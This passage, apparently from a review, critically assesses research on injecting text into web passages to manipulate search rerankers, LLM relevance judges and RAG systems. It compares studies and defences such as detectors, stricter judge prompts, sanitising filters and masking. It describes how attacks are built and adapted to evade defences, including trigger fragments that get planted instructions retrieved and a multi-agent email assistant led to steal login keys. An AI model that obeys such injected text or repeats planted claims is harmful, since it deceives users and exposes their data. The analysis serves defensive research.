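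RankZephyr was the hardest model to fool with easier targets, although it is a comparative LLM reranker like the ones that readily followed injected instructions. LLM rerankers may be better than small models at discounting superficial signs of relevance but worse at ignoring commands. No one has tested this on a single model. RankZephyr was trained specifically for ranking, which might make it less likely than a general-purpose LLM to follow instructions in a passage.

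### How well the sentences hide

CRAFT's passages look like ordinary text by automatic measures. Their perplexity, which is higher when text is less probable under a language model, averaged 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the unaltered passages and 135.3 for Brittle-BERT's. A classifier for grammatical acceptability gave them the same average score as the originals, 0.8, and passed more of them than of any other attack's passages. In a sample of 100 passages, a spam detector that looks for suspicious terms flagged only a few more of CRAFT's passages than of the originals.

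Like CRAFT, EMPRA and IDEM produced fluent text with lower perplexity than the originals. The tests covered only general filters for bad grammar and keyword spam. Bigdeli and colleagues did not ask people to look for the added sentences, and they did not train a detector on CRAFT's output, though they suggest doing so.

Some of the sentences CRAFT adds would puzzle a careful reader. In one failed attack, the query was about the length of a day on Venus, and the target passage listed processing times for disability hearings. CRAFT added a fluent sentence about Venus, but the passage stayed outside the top 50. An LLM classified 100 such failures on harder targets and attributed 67 to sentences on the wrong topic. On easier targets, the most common cause was a sentence that repeated what the passage already said.

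### What the extra work buys

CRAFT's main advantage over a pasted query is that it is less conspicuous. The evidence does not show that its trained LLM promotes passages better. Bigdeli and colleagues criticise query insertion as easy to detect but did not include it among their baselines. In *Order-Disorder*, a pasted query moved 74% of the last-placed candidates into the top 20 of a BERT-Large reranker. On MiniLM, CRAFT moved 22% to 57% of comparable targets into the top ten and 71% to 84% into the top 50. The two experiments used different models, queries and cut-offs.

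CRAFT also preserves the attacker's message, as a pasted query does. AttChain may not, since rewriting a passage can change what it says.

The attack requires access to a reranker and a fair amount of computation. Stage one covered 10,000 query-passage pairs, with several insertion points for each, and the training ran on four high-end GPUs. A public search engine would be poorly suited to this training because the attacker would have to wait for it to index each version of a page. Attackers would probably train on an open reranker instead, so the transfer results are a better guide to real attacks than the MiniLM results.

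Bigdeli and colleagues' procedure for using the trained LLM still relies on the reranker to supply the five top passages and to pick the best of several sentences and positions, although they say the LLM needs no further access to the reranker. They do not report how well the LLM's first attempt does without that selection.

The CRAFT paper also does not compare its method with simply asking an LLM that has not been trained for the attack to write a promotional sentence. *VerTox* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for whole documents written to outrank the best honest result. Direct prompting produced fluent text, often succeeded and took less time, but it reached first place less reliably than a generator trained on rewards from the ranking model. An attacker who only needs a place on the first page may therefore have little reason to train a generator.

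There is no common scale for comparing these attacks because the studies differ in how many competitors the target has, where it starts in the ranking, and what counts as success.

| Study | Rivals | Starting point | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and Lin, rerankers | About 100 passages | Random, scrambled or highly ranked passage | First place or top five |
| Qian and colleagues; Yin and colleagues | One or three passages | Less relevant passage | Model's first choice |
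| Xing and colleagues | About nine products | Random place in the list | Average rank |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | 999 passages | Ranks 51–100 or the last five | Top 10 or top 50 |

In every row, the target is already on the candidate list. An instruction to an LLM does not help a passage get onto that list, because BM25 and embedding models score the passage against the query and do not follow commands. An attacker with an unrelated page would also have to add query words, which would make the page easier to spot. CRAFT's sentences contain words from the query's subject, so they might help with both retrieval and reranking, but Bigdeli and colleagues used the embedding model only to rerank BM25's thousand candidates, not to search the full collection.

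## Defences and what each one costs

Tamber and Lin trained a classifier that caught at least 99% of the random sentences added to good answers on six of seven test sets. A second classifier, trained on a different kind of sentence, missed 12% to 26% of the same insertions. Even the better one would wrongly flag about 106,000 clean passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO. Other defences give the judge stricter instructions, clean passages before a model processes them, or make the ranker less sensitive to small edits. Most of them work well against one kind of inserted text and poorly against another.

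### Classifiers trained on attack passages

Tamber and Lin built both detectors from ModernBERT-base, a newer relative of BERT. For each training query, they made one attack passage by putting the query or its keywords into random or scrambled text, and another by adding sentences to a relevant passage. They chose the position and number of insertions at random. The detectors' training differed only in the added sentences, which came from MS MARCO for one and from ToxiGen's hateful statements for the other.

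The table gives error rates in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is for the detector trained on MS MARCO sentences and the second for the one trained on ToxiGen.

| Test set | Clean passages flagged | Pasted queries missed | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 26.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| TREC 2020 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 24.8 | 2.2 / 1.6 |
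| Climate-FEVER | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 18.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| FiQA | 3.2 / 12.6 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 12.9 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| NFCorpus | 1.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 4.6 | 1.0 / 13.7 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| SciFact | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 12.2 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 23.7 | 12.7 / 5.3 |

The detector trained on varied web sentences also recognised most of the hateful ones from ToxiGen, which it had never seen, but the detector trained on ToxiGen did not recognise most of the web sentences. ToxiGen's statements are somewhat repetitive, so a detector can probably learn their style without learning to notice a change of subject.

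Changing the training sentences also affected the detection of pasted queries, although both detectors had the same training on pasted queries. On SciFact, whose queries are claims, misses rose from 0.3% to 11.6%. A detector that has learned to flag any out-of-place sentence may miss fewer pasted claims than one that has learned to flag hate speech and pasted questions.

Tamber and Lin conclude that classifiers often miss attacks or flag clean text, especially in unfamiliar fields. This fits the results for the ToxiGen-trained detector, and for both detectors on TREC-COVID. They suspect that the many false alarms on FiQA come from the coarse language of its finance forums. But their conclusion is too pessimistic about the MS MARCO-trained detector, which missed at most 1.0% of random sentences on every dataset except TREC-COVID. Unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain its higher miss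 rate there, since it missed only 0.8% on SciFact's scientific abstracts.

In other ways, the test was easy. The attack passages were built the same way as the training data, and the random sentences came from MS MARCO even when the surrounding text was a scientific abstract, where the style of a web sentence may stand out. Tamber and Lin acknowledge that an attacker could blend the message into the text more smoothly. They also cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that detectors caught only the kinds of manipulation they were trained on.

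### A small error rate in a large collection

At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the better detector would flag about 106,000 of MS MARCO's 8,841,823 passages even if nobody had attacked the collection. Whether a flag is useful depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all passages are attacks, and the detector catches a share c of those and flags a share f of the clean ones, then

share of flagged passages that are attacks = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

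Suppose someone adds 1,000 attack passages to MS MARCO and the detector catches 99% of them. It flags 990 attacks and about 106,000 clean passages, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. A person checking the flagged passages by hand would read about 108 for each attack found. If attacks made up 1% of the collection, 45% of the flags would be correct.

Some of the false alarms may be reasonable, because search collections already contain badly extracted passages. A detector that flags one has found a real flaw, even though no attacker caused it.

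A search engine could limit the damage by checking only the passages it is about to show. With ten clean results and a 1.2% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag at least one result for about 11% of queries, assuming the errors are independent. With the ToxiGen-trained detector's 12.6% false-alarm rate on FiQA, that share would rise to 74%. The engine could also move flagged passages down instead of removing them, so a clean page flagged by mistake would still be listed.

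### Stricter instructions for the judge

A stricter prompt needs no extra training. Tamber and Lin added two rules to GPT-4o's grading instructions. One requires a grade of 0 for a passage with harmful content that is irrelevant to the query. The other forbids a grade of 3 for a passage with content that has no meaningful connection to the query or related topics.

The table gives S@3 / S@2+ in per cent, averaged over all positions and over one and two added sentences. The last column is the average distance between GPT-4o's grades and human grades on ordinary passages.

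| Queries and prompt | Random sentences | Hateful sentences | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, basic prompt | 42.5 / 96.6 | 24.0 / 76.9 | 0.563 |
| 2019, stricter prompt | 9.8 / 89.5 | 0.9 / 16.9 | 0.637 |
| 2020, basic prompt | 42.2 / 95.0 | 23.7 / 78.4 | 0.461 |
| 2020, stricter prompt | 11.1 / 90.5 | 1.2 / 17.3 | 0.564 |

Tamber and Lin say that the attacks still succeed too often under the stricter prompt, which is only partly fair for random sentences. The new rule forbids a 3 but allows a 2, so a judge that gives a 2 to a good answer containing a tyre advert has followed the prompt. The S@2+ of about 90% therefore partly reflects judges following the rule, and the roughly 10% that still got a 3 are the clearer failures. Hateful sentences were supposed to bring the score down to 0, and S@2+ for them fell by about 60 percentage points.

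An attacker could also evade the rule by adding a few words that link the tyres to the kitchen, because it applies only to content with no meaningful connection to the query's subject. The connecting sentences that IDEM and CRAFT generate would probably be enough to evade it.

The stricter prompt moved GPT-4o's grades further from human ones. On the 2019 queries, the error rose by 0.074, equivalent to one extra one-grade error for about every 14 passages. On the 2020 queries, it was one for every ten. Tamber and Lin do not report whether the extra errors came from grades that were too high or too low. Many were probably too low, because real passages often contain stray text that the human assessors ignored. In that case, some of the lower grades might follow the written scale better than the human grades. But the stricter prompt may also have made GPT-4o less likely to give any passage a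 3. Without the grades for clean passages, we can't tell how much of the drop in S@3 came from detecting the added sentence.

### Filters that clean the passage

A filter can remove suspicious text before the judge grades a passage. PromptArmor uses an LLM to find and delete injected content. Vo and colleagues tested it on the instructions and query phrases from their multilingual experiments. They also tested it on two kinds of text they designed to evade it: query variants, which GPT-OSS-20B produced by rewording the query, and distracting text, which resembles a normal passage but does not answer the query.

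The table gives false-positive rates in per cent, averaged over the eight languages.

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B, no filter | GPT-OSS-20B, filter | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31.1 | 20.4 | 47.5 | 28.9 |
| Query phrase | 28.0 | 19.5 | 34.3 | 28.6 |
| Query variant | not reported | 19.9 | not reported | 27.9 |
| Distracting text | not reported | 20.9 | not reported | 31.6 |

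Vo and colleagues write that PromptArmor reliably removes instructions but usually fails to remove query phrases, because LLMs do not recognise a repeated query as an injection. Their figures do not show this difference, since with the filter, the rates for query phrases are slightly lower than those for instructions with both judges. The figures may come from a second version of PromptArmor, which they built to look for pasted queries and say removes nearly all of them. They do not make clear which version they used.

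They also describe query variants as harder to filter than instructions. That holds for Qwen3 in English, where the rates after filtering were 32% for variants and 30% for instructions, but not on average across the languages. Distracting text is the clearest problem, at 35% for Qwen3 in English. Without the rates for variants and distracting text without the filter, we cannot tell how much it helped against either.

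When Vo and colleagues checked the filter's output by hand, they found that it sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text in passages with no clear injection. This damage could partly explain why all of Qwen3's filtered averages are above both of the paper's rates for untouched passages (23% and 26%). Running clean passages through PromptArmor would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. GPT-OSS also underrated more passages after filtering. With query phrases inserted, its false-negative rate was 3% to 4% without the filter and 4% to 7% with it.

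An LLM filter adds a model call for each passage, and an attacker can try to manipulate it with the same kind of instruction it is supposed to remove. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called SONAR that avoids this by using a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs scores instead of text, so it cannot carry out a command.

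SONAR compares each sentence of a retrieved document with the user's request and with the sentences around it. It removes sentences that conflict with the request, along with closely related neighbours, since an injected instruction may run over several sentences. Datta and colleagues report that this reduced the success of injected instructions to nearly zero and did better than nine other defences.

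SONAR would struggle to catch a pasted query, because no text agrees with the user's question better than the question itself. The tyre advert neither supports nor contradicts the egg question, but the same is true of the greetings, menus and background remarks on an honest page, so a filter strict enough to delete the advert might delete those as well.

Scoring each sentence for relevance has a similar difficulty. Suppose the answer's two relevant sentences score 0.9 and 0.8, and the advert scores 0.05 (invented figures). A ranker that uses the highest score ignores the advert, while one that uses the lowest rejects the whole answer because of one irrelevant sentence. Averaging lowers the answer's score to 0.58, but an attacker can raise it by adding more relevant sentences.

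### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(wₙ)] )

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity would be 40.

Text made by gradient-guided replacement often has high perplexity, and according to Tamber and Lin, perplexity filters have had some success against corpus poisoning passages made this way. But perplexity is averaged over the whole text. If an attacker adds six tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 to a 60-token passage with a perplexity of 40, the passage's perplexity rises only to about 62, and many legitimate passages with lists, names or bad formatting score that high. Checking short stretches separately would expose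 the six tokens, but it would presumably also flag more legitimate lists and names.

Fluent injected sentences are much harder for a perplexity filter to detect. When Bigdeli and colleagues collected successful attacks to train CRAFT, the added sentences raised average perplexity from 37.6 to 41.9 for easier targets and from 55.8 to 73.1 for harder ones. The second increase is substantial, but the unaltered passages in the two groups already differed by 18 points, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the altered passages would probably also flag many unaltered ones.

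Plain insertion should be even harder for a perplexity filter to catch, because the tyre advert and a pasted question are both ordinary prose. Pasting the question three times may even lower the perplexity, since a language model can easily predict the second and third copies. Of the texts in Tamber and Lin's experiments, the filter should reliably catch only the scrambled passages.

### Rankers that respond less to small edits

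Another option is to change the ranker through adversarial training. Developers alter training examples to mislead the model, then train it to rank them correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *RobustMask*. One, PGD, uses gradients to make small, harmful changes to the word vectors. The other trains on passages altered by PAT, the attack that adds a few trigger words.

They compared both with their own method, which makes many copies of a passage, masks a different random selection of words in each, and averages the ranker's scores. An attack that depends on a few words loses its effect in the copies where those words are masked.

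The method also aims at certification, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can bring a passage into the top ten. Suppose a passage has T words, the attacker replaces R of them and each copy keeps k words visible. The chance that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Copies without a replaced word score the same as before the attack. The attack can therefore raise the average score by at most βΔ, where β is the average score of the copies that do show a replaced word. If the tenth passage leads the eleventh by more than that, no replacement of R words in a lower passage can push it into the top ten.

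If a 60-word passage has three replaced words and the method masks 60% of the words, at least one replaced word is visible in 79% of the copies, so the attack can still affect most of them. Masking 90% lowers this to 28%, but leaves only six words visible in each copy.

The published proof appears to contain two mistakes. Its formula for Δ omits the "1 −", and its bound includes an extra factor, the probability of drawing one particular mask. For a normal passage, that factor is so small that almost any ranking would pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, an earlier method. These figures are hard to interpret unless the experiments used a corrected formula.

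The results against actual attacks do not depend on the proof. The table shows the percentage of target passages that reached the top ten on the 2019 TREC queries, and the ranking quality without an attack (nDCG over the first ten results). The paper labels the attack figures as defence success rates but discusses them as attack success rates, so lower percentages are better.

| Ranker | Quality without attack | Query added | Fluent collisions | PAT | PRADA |
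|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 0.710 | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| BERT, PGD training | 0.668 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| BERT, training on PAT | not reported | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| BERT, 30% masked | 0.717 | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| BERT, 60% masked | 0.715 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| BERT, 90% masked | not in the comparison | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

PGD training lowered ranking quality by about 6% and made fluent collisions more successful. Training on PAT's own output barely reduced PAT's success, although it helped more against pasted queries. Masking 60% of the words worked much better, cutting the success of an added query by almost two thirds while keeping ranking quality about the same as the unmasked ranker's 0.712. CertDR lowered quality to 0.661.

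The percentages are consistent with a test of about 42 passages per attack, in which case one passage changes a rate by 2.4 points. For BGE, an embedding model, masking 90% of the words reduced the rates for all four attacks to zero, but Liu, Chen and colleagues give no quality figure for that setting. A model that receives one word in ten may resist attacks partly because it responds weakly to everything. The researchers tested 50, 100 and 200 masked copies of each passage. With 50 copies, reranking 100 candidates requires 5,000 scores instead of 100. They consider this practical because the ranker is small and can process copies in parallel.

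The certificate covers only replaced words, not added ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues make pasted queries fit by putting the query at the start of the passage and cutting the same amount of text from the end, changing at most 5% of the passage. Three copies of a short query would take up far more than 5% of a typical MS MARCO passage.

Sentence injection is a more basic problem for random masking. The attacker adds an advert to a good answer and wants the passage to keep its high score, which it will if the ranker hardly reacts to small changes. Random masking can therefore help against a pasted query and still leave the answer with the advert near the top.

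### Defences against optimised poison

The defences with the most complete cost figures protect RAG systems against corpus poisoning. The simplest is to add a reranker after the retriever. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that a small MiniLM reranker lowered its poisoning attack's top-ten hit rate from 84.6% to 73.2%. MonoT5-base lowered it to 68.4%, and the small reranker combined with hybrid retrieval, which normally adds word matching to the embedding search, lowered it to 67.3%. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds.

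Those gains may not apply when an attacker pastes the query into a passage. Word matching gives a high score to a passage that contains the whole query, and so did many of the rerankers in earlier tests.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for poison that depends on a few fragile cues. Their method randomly hides some of a passage's tokens, or switches off parts of the model, 20 times. Each time, it computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters. For gradients g₁ to g_R, one measure of their agreement is

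agreement = ‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

Agreement is 1 if two gradients are both (1, 0), and 0.71 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method subtracts a penalty from the passage's score when agreement is low or when some runs differ widely from the average.

Yin, Qi and Cheng tested this with three poisoning attacks and three other defences on questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GRADA reranks passages using a graph of how similar they are to each other, GMTP looks for tokens that are improbable in context, and RAGuard repeatedly leaves out one passage and checks the answer. In the table, attack success is the share of answers that an LLM judged to state the attacker's false claim. Figures are percentages for HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, in that order.

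| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 / 75.6 / 89.1 | 0.9 / 16.5 / 8.1 | not reported |
| GRADA | 8.1 / 5.5 / 2.7 | 28.6 / 56.7 / 42.6 | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1 / 9.3 / 6.9 | 16.6 / 28.0 / 22.0 | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 37.7 / 30.7 / 38.5 | 35.1 / 40.6 / 45.0 | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 38.2 / 44.7 | 4.7 |

ProGRank stopped the attacks, but fewer than half of the answers were correct. When there was no attack, it lowered the usual measure of overlap with the right answer from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and a similar measure from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but raised exact matches on Natural Questions from 17.5% to 22.5%. GRADA was five times faster and gave more correct answers under attack on Natural Questions, so ProGRank is not clearly the better choice.

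The test used only 50 clean passages per query. A delay of nearly five seconds might be acceptable for a research assistant that answers a few hard questions, but not for ordinary web search.

Two of the three attacks included the query in the poisoned text along with optimised tokens, so the results are somewhat relevant to query injection. One pasted copy of the query might also produce unstable gradients, since hiding a few of its words could remove much of the match. Three copies would probably produce more stable gradients. An honest answer with one advert gets its score from many words throughout the text, so ProGRank is unlikely to penalise it.

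### Attackers who know the defence

Most attackers can change their text after a defence blocks it. Datta and colleagues describe how DataSentinel, a detector that hides a secret test answer in its prompt, failed every time against an attack adapted to it. A defence can also fail on a different task, even if the attacker hasn't deliberately adapted to it. On a set of coding tasks, attacks succeeded 82% of the time against a model trained with SecAlign to ignore injected instructions, compared with 83% for an undefended model.

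Some defence studies tested attacks adapted to the defence. When Yin, Qi and Cheng adapted the poisoning attacks to ProGRank, success rose from zero to between 1.6% and 3.4%, still far below the undefended rates. Datta and colleagues used gradient-guided replacement against SONAR's inference scores. *SilentRetrieval* also includes an attack adapted to reranking, but only against the smallest reranker it tested. Vo and colleagues tried a simpler adaptation, rewording the query without optimising the text against the filter.

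Tamber and Lin did not test their classifiers or their stricter prompt against attacks adapted to evade them. The classifier results suggest that an attacker could start by trying many versions of a passage. If a detector misses 0.8% of altered passages, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 55%, assuming the attempts are independent. An LLM can write that many versions of an advert in minutes, but the attacker also needs a way to check which ones pass. A search engine can make this harder by keeping its detector private and limiting how quickly outsiders can test new pages. Since Tamber and Lin have published their code, an attacker could train a similar detector and test versions on that instead, although text that passes the copy might not pass the original.

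## Whether the results carry over to deployed search and answer engines

In most experiments so far, researchers put the attack passage directly into the collection and tested one model at a time. A working search engine first has to find the page, then considers more than its text, and usually runs several models in sequence. Most of these differences make content injection harder but don't rule it out. In February 2026, a BBC journalist reported that ChatGPT and Google had repeated an invented claim within a day of his posting it on his personal website. But his page directly addressed what people would ask, so his test doesn't show that an unrelated message would have been repeated.

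### What the laboratory tests leave out

A search engine can rank only the pages it has crawled and indexed. It also has information about a page's website, which the models Tamber and Lin tested do not. Google says in its spam policies that it generally presumes a new page matches the overall quality of its domain, so a page on a poor site presumably starts at a disadvantage. An attacker can try to benefit from a better site's reputation by publishing there, which the policies also restrict. The age of a page may matter too, since an engine that favours fresh pages for queries about recent events would help an attacker on those queries and perhaps no others.

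Many systems split long pages into passages before embedding them, and the attacker doesn't know where the splits will be. If the pasted question ends up in one passage and the tyre advert in the next, the question promotes a passage without the advert. Splitting also makes the advert a larger share of the text. A 17-word advert is less than 2% of a 1,000-word page but 17% of a 100-word passage.

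Reciprocal rank fusion, a common formula for hybrid retrieval, gives each passage

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank)

Suppose a passage with a pasted query ranks 1st by keywords and 40th by vectors. Its combined score is 0.0264, which places it below an unmanipulated passage that ranks 10th on both lists (0.0286) but above one that ranks 20th on both (0.0250). An optimised string that ranks 1st by vectors but is missing from the keyword list scores only 0.0164, less than any passage in the top 60 of both lists. Hybrid retrieval should therefore be more effective against optimised strings than against pasted queries.

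Google's policies forbid most of the plain attacks. The rule on scraping covers pages copied from another site with slight changes, which is how Tamber and Lin made many of their sentence-injection passages. Other rules cover unnatural repetition of words and the mass production of pages that make little sense but contain search keywords. (The policies use "content injection" more narrowly, for hidden text or links that hackers add to someone else's page.) Google enforces the rules with automated systems and some human review, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it. The policies don't include detection rates, so we can't tell how many attacks get through. They also forbid automated queries, including rank checking, which should hamper attempts to train an attack like CRAFT on Google's rankings.

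### Passing two models in a row

In a two-stage system, the attack passage has to reach the retriever's candidate list and then do well with the reranker. The chance of both is

P(both) = P(passes retriever) · P(passes reranker, given that it passed the retriever)

Testing each model separately does not show how often the same passage succeeds with both. When scrambled passages began with three copies of the query, 73.4% reached BGE-large's top five and 72.8% reached MonoT5-large's. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 53% for both, which assumes that success with one model is independent of success with the other. Without that assumption, the overlap could be anywhere from 46% to 73%.

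The true figure is probably above 53%, because some queries are easier to attack than others. Suppose each of two models ranks attack passages highly in 90% of cases for the easy half of the queries and 10% for the hard half. Each model's overall rate is 50%, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But even if the models err independently on any given query, both rank the passage highly in 81% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Models trained on the same data may also share weaknesses, which would increase the overlap.

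Tamber and Lin compared BGE-large, MonoT5-large and GPT-4o and found that many passages with added sentences succeeded against more than one model. They also tested passages with pasted queries and keywords, and many of these ranked first with both BGE-large and MonoT5-large. Some passages succeeded against only one model, while others succeeded against each possible pair or all three. However, high success rates would produce a good deal of overlap by chance, and Tamber and Lin do not calculate how much.

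Even a full set of overlap counts would not give the success rate for a working system. In a working system, the attack passage has to reach only the candidate list, not the retriever's top five, but it would probably face stronger competitors there than those BM25 supplied.

### Bringing planted instructions into the results

An attack on an answer engine has a further step, because the LLM must act on the text that the search step retrieves. Studies of prompt injection have often assumed that the LLM already has the malicious text, for example because the user asks about the latest email and the attacker sent it. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested that assumption in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026). For each of 100 ordinary queries in each of 11 BEIR collections, they added one malicious instruction, and an embedding model never ranked it in the top five.

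They therefore split the attacker's text into a short trigger fragment, which gets the text into the results, and an attack fragment, which carries the instruction. To find a trigger, a program tries batches of random strings, keeps those that bring the whole text closest to the target query, and draws the next batch mostly from tokens common in the best ones. The program needs the vectors that the embedding model returns but not the model's weights. Finding a trigger takes up to 150,000 calls to the model but costs only $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

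With triggers of five to ten tokens, the text reached the top five for nearly every query in seven of the collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, success rates typically exceeded 80% only with about 15 tokens, so the abstract's claim of "near-100% retrieval" on all 11 is overstated. Collection size made no visible difference. Success depended on how similar the fifth-best legitimate passage was to the query, since the attack has to beat that score. On MS MARCO, that similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

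The attack's success depended on which model the attacker optimised the trigger for. A trigger made with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while triggers made with OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested. On OpenAI's model, a trigger that worked in 80% of cases at the start of the text almost never worked when placed 20 tokens later. A menu or title that a search system puts before the page's text could therefore disable such a trigger by accident, unless the attacker expects it and optimises for the later position.

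Chang and colleagues then tested complete systems. In a RAG system, one added document made most of 11 open LLMs give a fixed answer to nearly every question. They also built email assistants and searched one person's mailbox from the Enron collection, using ten questions and running each test five times. The table covers the most serious attack, in which GPT-4o runs a program that steals the user's login keys.

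| Malicious text | One agent: in top five | One agent: attack succeeds | Several agents: in top five | Several agents: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone, given directly to the LLM | no search | 2% | no search | 58% |
| Pasted query and instruction | 100% | 2% | 100% | 56% |
| Trigger and instruction | 100% | 4% | 100% | 72% |
| Trigger, query and instruction | 100% | 2% | 100% | 80% |

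Retrieval was perfect in every searched condition, so it cannot explain the differences in success. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusts what another agent passes to it and never receives the email or the user's question. But they also changed the wording of the instruction for the multi-agent system, which may account for part of the rise from about 3% to between 56% and 80%. In the multi-agent system with GPT-4o-mini, the pasted query succeeded more often than the trigger and query combined (56% against 36%).

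The table also undercuts the paper's claim that pasted queries barely help with retrieval. In four of the five email tests, they reached the top five every time. In the fifth, the rate was 56% with GPT-4o, partly because the agent had reworded the user's question before searching. Pasted queries probably also face less competition in a single mailbox than on the web. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on hybrid retrieval, rerankers or any deployed system.

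### Collections with more correct passages

An attack passage has to score higher when the collection holds more good answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13 attacks and 7 defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They made two larger versions of each of five question-answering datasets by adding passages that contain the correct answer.

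Each cell in the table shows how often the attacker got the intended output, in per cent, for the original dataset, then for the medium and large expansions. PoisonedRAG's black-box version puts the query in front of text that supports a false answer, and the prompt-injection attack uses an instruction to the LLM. CorruptRAG-AS and CorruptRAG-AK optimise each poisoned text individually. The jamming attack uses an instruction to make the system refuse to answer.

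| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 / 11 / 3 | 81 / 30 / 8 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94 / 16 / 8 | 90 / 33 / 10 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 / 14 / 0 | 76 / 7 / 2 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 / 50 / 20 | 96 / 66 / 44 |
| Jamming by instruction | 85 / 3 / 2 | 68 / 0 / 0 |

The benchmark's introduction names CorruptRAG-AS as the attack that remains effective on the expanded datasets, but the results show that it is CorruptRAG-AK.

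Correct passages seem to help both by pushing poisoned texts out of the results and by giving the LLM better evidence when some poisoned texts remain. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the score for retrieving poisoned texts halved in the medium expansion, from 0.96 to 0.48, while attack success fell by more than four fifths. In the expanded collections, retrieving more passages brought in more of the poisoned texts but did not raise attack success.

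For a common question such as how long to boil an egg, the web probably resembles the expanded datasets, since thousands of pages give the same answer. For a question about a small company or a recent event, it may be closer to the original datasets. The success of an attack also depends on the system's design. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that poison written for a simple RAG system often worked on more elaborate ones, but much less often on those that decide for each question whether to search. It also worked less well in multi-turn conversations.

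### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Google

The BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, chose a question that no honest page answered. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his little-visited website, ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first. He says that within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google gave the ranking as fact when asked. He also invented a group of traffic officers known for hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, repeated the names and details he had made up.

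Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew of the problem and were working on it. Search specialists told him that tricks this basic would no longer fool ordinary search engines.

The test covers several steps that the laboratory studies leave out. The systems found a new page on a minor site, retrieved it and used it in an answer. But the page had almost no competition for the query. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Although the page was false, all of it was relevant, so a perfect relevance model would also have ranked it first. Injecting the query into the ferry passage would be a much harder test of the same systems.

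A second journalist's attempt shows how quickly competition changes the result. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article naming herself the champion. One of the two systems (Germain does not remember which) still named him. He thinks the most likely reason is that his claim by then also appeared in his BBC article and several blog posts. The BBC article said the claim was untrue, so if he is right, even a correction may have strengthened the claim.

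### Reports of commercial abuse

The evidence that businesses do this for profit is less direct. Germain says he found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial content. He also cites an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to searches for the best product of some kind cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. Such a list is self-serving but not necessarily false, and the interview does not explain how the study chose its searches. An AI answer may repeat a claim without a clear source, whereas a results page shows which site makes it.

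Chang and colleagues cite a security flaw called EchoLeak as a real incident. It let an attacker extract private data from an AI assistant by sending a malicious email, without any action by the user. Its entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, shows that the flaw existed but not that criminals used it.

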